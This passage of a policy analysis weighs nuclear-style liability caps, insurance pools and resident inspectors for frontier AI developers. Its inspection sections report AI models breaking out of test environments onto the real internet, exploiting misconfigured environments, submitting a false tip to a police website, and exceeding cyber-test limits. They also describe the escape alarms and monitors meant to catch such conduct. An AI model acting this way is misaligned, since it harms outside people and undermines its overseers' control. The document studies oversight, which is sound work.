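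Bessent was objecting to an arrangement in which the government takes over a company's responsibility. That would describe an indemnity like the one Congress gave reactor owners in 1957. It is a less accurate description of Trout's plan, under which a developer would have to insure itself for as much as $200 billion. But any cap leaves some damage unpaid, and an official who has promised not to "absolve" AI companies would find even a high one awkward to defend. (For human extinction, the danger Bessent mentioned, the liability rule would make no difference afterward, since nobody would be left to sue.)

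The government also has less reason to offer liability relief than it had in 1957, when reactor builders were threatening to stop work. AI companies are already building frontier models under ordinary liability. Bessent said they could slow down whenever they liked.

Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland found legal experts who doubted that those laws could hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, said it was unsettled whether developers were legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. If Hayum is right, developers may face little liability even without a waiver.

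Several proposals would increase that liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 puts strict liability on the developer, as Trout's plan does, but the two differ on the cap. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has promised a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for new regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

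Some supporters of oversight also want liability to reinforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for a testing requirement that cannot block a release. On this view, capping developers' liability in return for accepting tests would remove one of their main reasons to take the tests seriously.

The administration may since have offered developers a narrower kind of relief. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's site, says that in November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The post is weak evidence of a policy change.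 If it is correct, the government would be offering legal relief in exchange for information, but the relief would cover action by federal agencies, not lawsuits by victims.

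## Could AI developers' liability be limited and pooled like reactor owners'?

Congress could copy the nuclear scheme for AI on a small scale, but building a fund large enough for a catastrophe would be much harder. The nuclear scheme depends on five conditions: builders would not go ahead without coverage, a release of radiation is easy to recognize, one company can be held liable for each accident, many owners can share the cost, and insurers will sell the first layer of coverage. AI meets these conditions only partly, if at all.

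### Developers are already building

AI developers are investing heavily without the protection from lawsuits that reactor builders were waiting for in 1956. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, more than its revenue that year.

The government therefore doesn't need to offer a cap to get AI models built, and Congress can impose inspections by law. But if the government wanted developers to accept inspectors voluntarily, a cap might not be enough to persuade them. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of a judgment that would take everything it has. A $20 billion cap would save it $80 billion if that happened, or $80 million a year on average. If inspections caused a one-week delay to a model that brings in $10 billion a year, the developer would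 lose about $190 million in revenue. On these invented numbers it would refuse the deal, and a developer that underestimated its risk would be even more likely to refuse.

Insurers could change this by withdrawing cover. Trout notes that developers can hardly do business with large corporate customers without general liability and cyber insurance. Customers whose own insurers exclude AI may also ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to pay for any harm. Microsoft and OpenAI already indemnify business customers against copyright claims. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no upper limit. Developers would value a cap more as they took on more of this risk.

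A judgment could have the same effect, but it would probably have to be very large. Sellers also describes a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover, and Anthropic kept developing AI. A disaster would not necessarily help developers get a cap either, since the public might not want to protect them. Congress passed Price-Anderson before any commercial reactor had had a serious accident.

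Anthropic's stock market filing shows that the company worries about liability on this scale. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." But companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and Anthropic was raising money to continue its work. General Electric's 1957 threat to stop work on the Dresden plant was much stronger evidence that a company needed protection from liability.

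### What would count as an AI accident?

Instruments can detect radiation, and a reactor release happens at a specific place and on a specific date, so the NRC can ask whether a substantial amount left the site and whether it did substantial damage. Tran (2026) compares compensation schemes for cross-border harms in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* and expects disputes over what would count as an insurable "AI incident".

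A draft definition might cover any event in which a developer's model, or a copy of it, carried out or assisted actions that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. Both thresholds come from the bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. The definition would apply only if the harm would probably not have happened without the model. Victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

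Suppose criminals steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone with suitable computers run it. They then use the model to shut down hospital networks. The damage can be measured, but the logs that would tie it to the model are on the thieves' machines. EconoFact points out that insurers who try to exclude AI from their policies can also find it hard to prove whether AI was involved. If the theft happened two years before the attack, the law would also have to settle which year's insurance pays.

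An insurer could also refuse to pay if a foreign government stole the model, by calling the attack an act of war. Price-Anderson doesn't cover acts of war, and according to Trout, existing business policies almost certainly exclude them. By contrast, Tran explains that the international nuclear conventions hold a reactor's operator liable even for a terrorist attack, on the theory that the operator is best placed to guard the plant. A similar rule for stolen weights would give AI developers a strong reason to protect them.

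A pathogen designed with a model's help is the hardest case. In a short essay on nuclear insurance and AI, Reddy contrasts the clear path from a reactor failure to its victims with a biological attack in which a model's answers are several steps removed from the harm. Suppose investigators decide that the attacker had a 60 percent chance of success without the model and a 90 percent chance with it. Two-thirds of the attacks that succeed with the model's help would have succeeded without it, so the draft would exclude this attack, even though the model raised the chance of success by half.

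The law could instead make the developer pay a third of the damage, much as a presidential commission proposed for radiation victims in 1990. But the 60 and 90 percent figures are guesses, and each side would hire experts to dispute them. Reddy suggests legal presumptions about causation and transparency rules that would let investigators reconstruct what happened. A presumption could make a developer pay for an attack that its model barely affected, but without one, victims would usually lose.

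The draft works best for an agent that acts against its instructions. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, after which the model breaks into bank accounts. The system itself does the damage, as in a reactor accident, and the developer or its customer probably has a record of what the model did. The remaining problem is whether to count the thefts separately or together. If the agent takes $15,000 from each of 100,000 accounts, the total is $1.5 billion, but each theft is far below the threshold. Insurers commonly treat all the claims from one underlying error as a single claim, and the law could do the same.

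An official body would have to make these decisions quickly, often using evidence that the developer holds. It could reasonably start with agents and stolen models and leave pathogens to a separate rule. Harms such as election interference would stay outside the scheme. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law handles those harms badly anyway, because they are hard to describe as injuries or property damage.

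### Who should answer for a model?

A reactor has one licensed owner, whereas an AI system may involve a developer that trained the model, a deployer that built a product on it, and a user who gave the instruction. If a hospital's scheduling agent deletes patient records, any of the three could have made the decisive mistake.

The developer is usually the best party to hold liable when it runs the model on its own computers. It can see how people use the model, suspend an account and correct a fault for every customer at once. Trout sees a growing consensus among scholars that, with some caveats, developers can generally prevent harm more cheaply than users or deployers. Developers also tend to have more money. Tran worries that if liability fell on the companies building products, many would be small firms or startups that could not bear it, particularly in poorer countries.

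One objection to channeling all liability to a single party is that it is unfair. Germany and Austria disputed the plan to channel liability to reactor operators when European governments negotiated the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty on nuclear liability. Tran describes the underlying concern that negligent people elsewhere would escape responsibility. For AI, the developer's cover could pay victims first, and the developer could then recover the money from a deployer that deliberately disabled a safeguard. Victims would still have one place to claim, and deployers would keep a reason to be careful. But insurers would have to accept some of the lawsuits over blame that channeling is meant to avoid.

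This arrangement fails when a developer releases a model's weights openly. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

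Congress could hold the original developer liable for harm done by any copy of an openly released model. No insurer could estimate that risk, because it would depend on what strangers did with the model for years afterward, so the rule might amount to a ban on open release. Congress could instead hold whoever runs the copy liable, but a criminal or a three-person startup can't pay for a catastrophe. American courts might lean toward the second rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that these courts typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after it has left the manufacturer's control.

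Exempting open models from the scheme would also reward developers for releasing weights, since they would then avoid both premiums and liability. A levy at release, paid into a compensation fund, would reduce that advantage. But regulators would have to set it without knowing how people would use the model, and foreign developers might not pay it. Nuclear law has no precedent for this problem, because reactor owners do not distribute copies of their reactors for others to run.

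### The arithmetic of a five-member pool

The nuclear scheme spreads its second layer over 95 reactors. If the five companies that Ramakrishnan names as frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) shared the cost equally, each would owe far more:

| Pool | Members | Each owes after an accident | Each pays per year, at the reactor owners' pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor owners' second layer, $15.8 billion | 95 reactors | $165.9 million | $24.7 million |
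| The same sum from AI developers | 5 companies | $3.2 billion | About $470 million |
| $200 billion from AI developers | 5 companies | $40 billion | About $6 billion |

The five companies could probably afford the smaller AI pool. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025, and $470 million would have been less than 4 percent of that. The larger pool would be harder to afford. Trout judged in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt many AI startups, though companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise more money. Alphabet and Meta, with revenues in the hundreds of billions, could pay $40 billion over several years. Basing shares on revenue would ease the burden on the smaller companies, but one or two large ones would then pay most of the bill.

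A small pool is also more vulnerable to a member not paying. The nuclear fund loses about 1 percent of its money if the owner of a single reactor defaults, while a fund with five developers would lose a fifth if one of them did. The developer that caused the accident is the most likely to default, and the other four would then have to pay $50 billion each to reach $200 billion.

The one advantage of having only five developers in the pool is that each would bear a fifth of the shared cost of its own carelessness, compared with about 1 percent for the owner of one reactor. Suppose each developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that uses up the $200 billion. Each would then pay an average of $200 million a year, of which $40 million would be for its own accidents. The other $160 million would be for accidents by its four rivals, so it would still have a large stake in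 what they did.

#### When several models fail together

Pooling works best when members have accidents at different times. Reactors at separate sites mostly do, but AI models could share a weakness if their developers use the same software component or training method, and one attack might defeat the safeguards of several models. Even a single company's error can lead to many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a camera system on a production line that passes a whole defective batch, resulting in thousands of identical claims.

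The law would have to decide whether a shared flaw causes one incident or several. Suppose a flaw disables the safeguards on three developers' models in the same week and leads to $200 billion of damage through each. If that counts as one incident, the pool covers only a third of the damage. If it counts as three, as three reactor releases would under Price-Anderson, every developer owes $120 billion, including the three that already face claims of their own, and much of the industry could go bankrupt at once.

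#### Would rivals pay for one another?

Congress made reactor owners share accident costs in 1975, when most of them were regulated utilities with separate territories. AI developers compete for the same customers. A careful company might resent insuring a reckless one that was taking its business, and the reckless one would gain from the others' caution. Trout thinks this is a reason for joint insurance, because an accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them. But the companies would have to share information with competitors and avoid breaking antitrust law, so Trout doubts they would organize it unprompted.

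Charging pool members only after an accident would probably not make them police one another. Trout points out that it did not have that effect on reactor owners before Three Mile Island. If developers paid premiums in advance, they would notice the cost every year.

Trout would therefore have Congress require catastrophe insurance and encourage developers to form a mutual. If they couldn't agree, the government would make insurers cover them jointly, at a higher price. The law would also bar developers from using a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Otherwise, Alphabet could meet the requirement by insuring itself, which would add no outside check on its risks.

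Foreign companies are harder to include. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to obstruct any international pool, because each country has an incentive to protect its own industry and leave others to bear the harm. The nuclear conventions had similar trouble with states that did not join. An American pool could still compensate American victims of American models, but developers outside it could compete without paying premiums.

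### How much will insurers cover?

Until recently, most ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI." In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Lyons, the broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms "arising out of" generative AI, including systems that produce text or code.

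It is not yet clear how much cover has disappeared. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely insurers applied them until customers renewed their policies. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. That number does not give the share of policies affected, but it shows that some insurers were already using the exclusions. The regulated standard market offered no product to replace the missing cover.

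Developers have some insurance for smaller losses. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites people familiar with OpenAI's policy who said it had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million that American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) provides for one reactor site. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* reports the company's concern that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic loss. That alone would not rule out insurance, since no single insurer could cover a reactor in 1956 either.

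The price is a better sign of how insurers see the risk. After talking with insurers, Trout expects a few would sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for roughly 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a 10 percent premium implies losing the whole limit once a decade. ANI's average premium for a one-reactor site is about 0.2 percent of the limit. The difference may partly reflect real danger and partly just the insurers' uncertainty.

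Trout expects insurers not to offer cover much beyond $500 million unless the government intervenes. With a mutual insurer or a compulsory insurance pool, developers might carry $2 billion or more. At an annual premium of 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which Trout thinks the major developers could afford.

The most coverage a company can get from commercial insurers appears to be about $20 billion, which is the most Trout thinks any company has across all its liability and property policies. This is a problem for Trout's own 2024 plan, which would pair a liability cap of about $200 billion with insurance for the same amount. Commercial insurers could cover at most a tenth of that, and developers or the government would have to cover the rest.

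#### Can anyone price the risk?

Reddy doubts that the nuclear method would transfer easily to AI. Reactor designs were fairly stable and physics limited the ways they could fail, whereas AI models change rapidly and their failures are poorly understood. Reddy thinks insurers would need standard safety tests, and better ways of examining a model's inner workings, before they could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

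Trout is more hopeful, arguing that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they know what to look for. A 1981 study calculated that reactor premiums implied serious core damage once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later analysis of actual events found that the insurers' figure was closer. But this comparison may overstate the insurers' skill, because the premium study came out after Three Mile Island and the government's estimate came before it.

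Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not considered. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. A first AI disaster could make insurers withdraw in the same way, just when developers most needed cover, so a law requiring AI insurance would need a plan for replacing lost coverage.

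Trout concludes that insurance could make developers more careful about catastrophes, but only with a well-designed requirement to buy it. Trout thinks even crude pricing might help, because a company whose premiums rise as it grows has a reason to deploy its models less widely. An insurer could also demand particular precautions without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. This seems right for known precautions, such as stronger security around model weights, but less convincing for dangers that the developers' own researchers don't yet understand.

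#### Should the government pay for the rest?

Reddy wants the government to back private insurance for losses as large as those from an engineered pandemic. That would help victims, but it would not make developers more careful unless the government charged for the protection according to risk, as Trout proposes.

Tran also objects on grounds of fairness. Governments accepted liability for COVID-19 vaccines partly because everyone gained from rapid vaccination, but private companies develop AI largely for profit. A public guarantee could leave taxpayers covering the losses while shareholders keep the gains. Tran proposes no specific design but concludes that AI will probably need several layers, including strict liability, shared compensation funds and some channeling, and that political rivalry may be as large an obstacle as the technology.

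### Full liability and its limits

The alternative is to leave liability uncapped. Van der Merwe and colleagues give several reasons to value ordinary lawsuits even where regulation exists. Courts can judge a new technology case by case, without waiting for a regulator to update its rules. Companies find it harder to influence judges across many states than a single federal agency. And a developer that might have to pay for harm has an incentive to take precautions that no rule requires. A cap would weaken this incentive most for the richest companies, because they have the most to lose above it.

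Damages beyond a company's assets add no deterrence, as defenders of a cap usually reply, and this is a serious problem for a startup whose main assets are its staff and its software. But that is a reason for compulsory insurance, or for rules that prevent the accident, not for a cap below what a rich company could pay. Even without a cap, a company may not face full liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

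In the 2024 plan, Trout treated developers' inability to pay as the main reason they would take too little care. By December 2025, Trout had concluded that the race for customers, overconfidence and the temptation to leave safety research to others probably mattered more. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is an intuition rather than evidence, but if it is right, neither unlimited liability nor a high cap would change developers' behavior very much, and direct rules on safety would matter more than either.

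Insurers do not need a legal cap to limit their losses. An insurer that sells a $2 billion policy can lose $2 billion on it, whether the developer's liability stops there or continues to $200 billion. Congress could therefore require developers to carry $2 billion of insurance and leave them liable for any damage above that, as states do with drivers at smaller amounts. Victims would have insurance to claim against, the insurer would have a reason to check the developer's precautions, and a rich developer would still have its own money at stake. A cap would also protect the developer's shareholders, and the government has little reason to do that unless it gets something valuable in return.

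## What could a resident inspector see and do inside an AI company?

A resident inspector at an AI company could read the records of what its models did, check that safeguards were switched on, and question the people who run training. Identifying violations would be harder, because AI developers have no license that sets technical limits, as a reactor's does. Outside evaluators have already had some of this access, on terms they agreed on with the companies.

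### The control room, the logbook and the license

Most of what an NRC resident looks at has a rough equivalent in an AI company:

| At a reactor | At an AI company | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Control room and alarms | Screens and automatic monitors that follow training runs and working agents | Whether the monitors are on, and how quickly staff answer an alert |
| Operators' logbook | Transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did | Whether they are complete, and whether a model acted on outside systems |
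| Positions of valves and switches | Settings of test environments, and what agents have permission to do | Whether a sealed environment really is sealed |
| Corrective action records | Lists of known faults and past incidents | Whether the same fault keeps coming back |
| Guards and fences | Controls on who can copy a model's weights | Whether people who have left still have access |
| Technical limits in the license | The company's own safety policy | Whether the company does what it promised |

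A safety policy is a poor substitute for a license, since the company wrote it and can rewrite it. The other equivalents are closer to their nuclear counterparts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an alarm that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An inspector could stage a harmless escape attempt and time the response, much as an NRC resident watches a test of a backup pump.

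During a training run, which can last for months, developers save copies of the unfinished model. An inspector could ask how each copy did on safety tests, and whether anyone considered stopping after a bad result. The inspector could also list the unreleased models that staff were using internally and see which safeguards were off. This would directly check Chan and Manning's warning that developers have often run models without any safeguards.

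The fault lists might be the most revealing records. Anthropic's monitors found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, although no outside system was compromised. Engineers can fix such faults one at a time without asking why they recur, as Davis-Besse's staff did when they kept cleaning the air coolers.

The logs are too large for a person to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Software picked out 9.2 million of them, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 77 years to get through those 9.2 million. Inspectors would have to rely on AI for most of the reading, preferably a model from a different developer, because the company's own model might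 overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

The same search gives some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, but it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic noticed those transcripts only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's staff did not find the break-in themselves, but Anthropic might have taken longer to find it without having to prepare records for them.

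### What powers would the inspector need?

NRC resident inspectors have unannounced access to nuclear plants. The equivalent at an AI company would be a permanent account that lets the inspector search the logs without notifying the staff who produced them. The inspector would also need to talk to employees in private and attend the meetings where managers decide whether to continue a training run or release a model.

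Much of a resident's influence at a reactor comes from the repair deadlines in the license. Regulators could write similar deadlines for AI. Suppose a rule required a developer to stop its internal agents if the system monitoring them was broken for 24 hours. If an inspector discovered on Tuesday morning that the monitor had recorded nothing since noon on Monday, the company would have until noon on Tuesday to fix it or stop the agents, and nobody would have to prove that an agent had done anything dangerous.

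Without such rules, the inspector could only warn the company and a supervisor at the agency. The agency would need its own authority to stop a model in an emergency. The outline of the SAFE AI Act would give the government that authority.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the submission, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable."

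Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026). It describes several kinds of misbehavior on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form, but does not name the affected organizations. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but it briefed the White House, notified the government agencies involved and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

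A resident would have had several chances to notice the problem:

| When | What there was to notice | What the resident would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 18 | A model was going to make up its own tasks on live websites, where it could submit forms | A habit of reviewing test plans |
| July 18 or 19 | The model had sent a form to a police department | A daily search for forms sent to outside sites |
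| After July 30 | Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins during other tests | The sense to ask which other tests used live websites |

The best chance came before the test, when blocking form submissions would have prevented the tip. Reading transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed it. Someone who read 200 every working day would get through about 50,000 a year, or one in 10,000 of those Anthropic later searched. Anthropic's new alarm might not have helped, because it checks for escapes and unexpected internet access, and this model was supposed to be on live webpages. The right search is also easy to design after learning what went wrong, but in July a resident might have been searching for break-ins.

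The duty to report is less clear. An NRC resident who found a comparable mistake would tell the operators and a supervisor at once. But no general federal law required Anthropic to tell anyone about the tip. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," which it defines mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The draft bill Anthropic showed lawmakers covered far larger harms, so it would not have applied either. The White House task force's warning to disclose incidents immediately came in October.

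If a model does something unintended to an outside person or organization, as in this incident, a simple rule could give the developer 72 hours from discovery to tell them. The developer could also report minor cases to the regulator in a monthly list. If a resident had found the tip on July 19, the police would have known by July 22. The monthly list matters because one fake tip does little harm, but a series of them would show that models were regularly acting on real websites without permission. A test as strict as the NRC's new one for minor problems could leave such tips out of public reports.

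### What outside evaluators have already seen

METR has had unusually wide access. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

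In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support within hours. By mid-October, six METR employees had workspace and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

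METR had already begun to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Between August 12 and October 29, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work. They held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80 percent.

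The public cannot check much of this. Under the agreement described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so Amodei's promise arguably held, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

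Access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. Using the private numbers, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

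OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Under the terms described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehavior that the company's own monitors missed in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

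Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An NRC resident inspector, by contrast, doesn't need the plant owner to confirm what a worker said before reporting it to the agency. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the project and the choice of evaluators but says it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give them the same access as employees.

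### Inspecting without a license

NRC resident inspectors can compare what they see with limits the owner has already accepted, such as the one on unexplained leakage. Davis-Besse shows that a plant can meet such a limit and still be unsafe, but the inspector and the owner both know what the limit is.

METR's work shows how hard this would be with AI. Suppose a license required extra safeguards once a company's progress reached twice its earlier rate. METR estimated from Anthropic's test scores that progress had reached 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The company and the inspector could reasonably disagree about whether the company had crossed the limit.

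The Institute for Security and Technology found the same problem throughout OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal regulation. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how close AI is to improving itself without human help, or how likely people are to lose control of it. They lack agreed methods even for testing whether AI can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Agreeing on definitions is also slow. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of a covered incident was still not settled.

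*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify what they say. An inspector could likewise check each company against its own policy. The weakness is that a company could get into trouble for breaking precise promises but would have little to violate if its policy were vague.

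Some checks don't depend on a theory of what makes AI dangerous. In all four break-ins that Anthropic reported by September, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An inspector could have checked for this by trying to load an outside webpage from inside the test environment. An inspector could also check whether the logs are complete, whether a monitor is running and who can copy the weights. A resident inspector could start with checks like these while researchers work on better tests of the models themselves.

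### Fast models, scattered work and scarce inspectors

A reactor's main equipment stays in place for decades, so what a resident learns about it remains useful. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If an AI inspector trained for 18 to 24 months, as a senior NRC resident once needed to, three to eight of these reports would appear during the training. The rules would also need frequent revision. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology, which at present is usually the developers.

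Distance is less of a problem because engineers control training runs through software and rarely need to be near the computers. An inspector with the right account could follow a run in another state. A desk at headquarters would still help, because people mention things in conversation that they would not write down. An inspector would also need access to contractors' records, because some of the work happens at other companies. For example, one outside partner built all of the evaluations in which Claude broke into real systems.

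Finding qualified people may be the hardest part. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a resident cost $500,000 a year, including computing and support, two residents at each of five developers would use half of that. Congress could make the developers pay instead, as reactor owners pay the NRC. That would not fully solve the problem, because AI companies can pay far more than the government and hire from the same small group of experts. Of the people credited in *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, Dean Ball, whose plan for private governance appeared earlier, has moved to OpenAI, and another has gone to work for California's emergency services office.

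Any inspector could also leak a company's secrets. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) discloses two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but counts both incidents as near misses. Keeping evaluators on company equipment reduces this risk, but they would still remember what they saw. The NRC moves its inspectors every few years to keep them objective. Moving inspectors between AI companies in the same way would send people who know one developer's secrets to work at its competitors. An AI regulator might have to choose between longer postings and a waiting period between companies.

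### Who would the inspector answer to?

Government inspectors depend on the government's own independence, and CAISSI is not in a strong position. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that it has reported informally to the White House. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

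The center had problems before this. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has filled in since. The center stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why. If CAISI employed the resident inspectors today, they might find serious problems that the public never heard about.

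The NRC also faces political pressure, as the inspection cuts after Trump's 2025 executive order show. But its commissioners vote on major changes, it receives income from fees, and it has long published its inspection reports. Congress would have to give an AI inspectorate similar protections, including a duty to publish its reports.

The British government's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can report embarrassing results, including ones that reflect badly on itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in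 its cyber tests.

### The case for private auditors

In September 2026, a paper by 22 authors, including scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested embedding auditors in AI companies. The White House has chosen outside auditors, and frontier developers have until December 31 to hire them.

Private auditors have advantages over government inspectors. They can start before Congress passes a law, and a president can't fire their directors or transfer their staff. They can also pay better than the government and hire people who already know how to test frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need this expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does fairly well by that standard. It took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and it reports raising about $71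 million in commitments over six months.

But METR does depend on AI companies, which it says have given it access and free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, which gives an evaluator some reason to be tactful. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favor, but a regulator would not normally let a company choose an inspector it had tried to buy.

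A private auditor also has no power to stop a model, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep the promises they made in the White House accord. Audits done for the December deadline could therefore be thorough at some companies and superficial at others.

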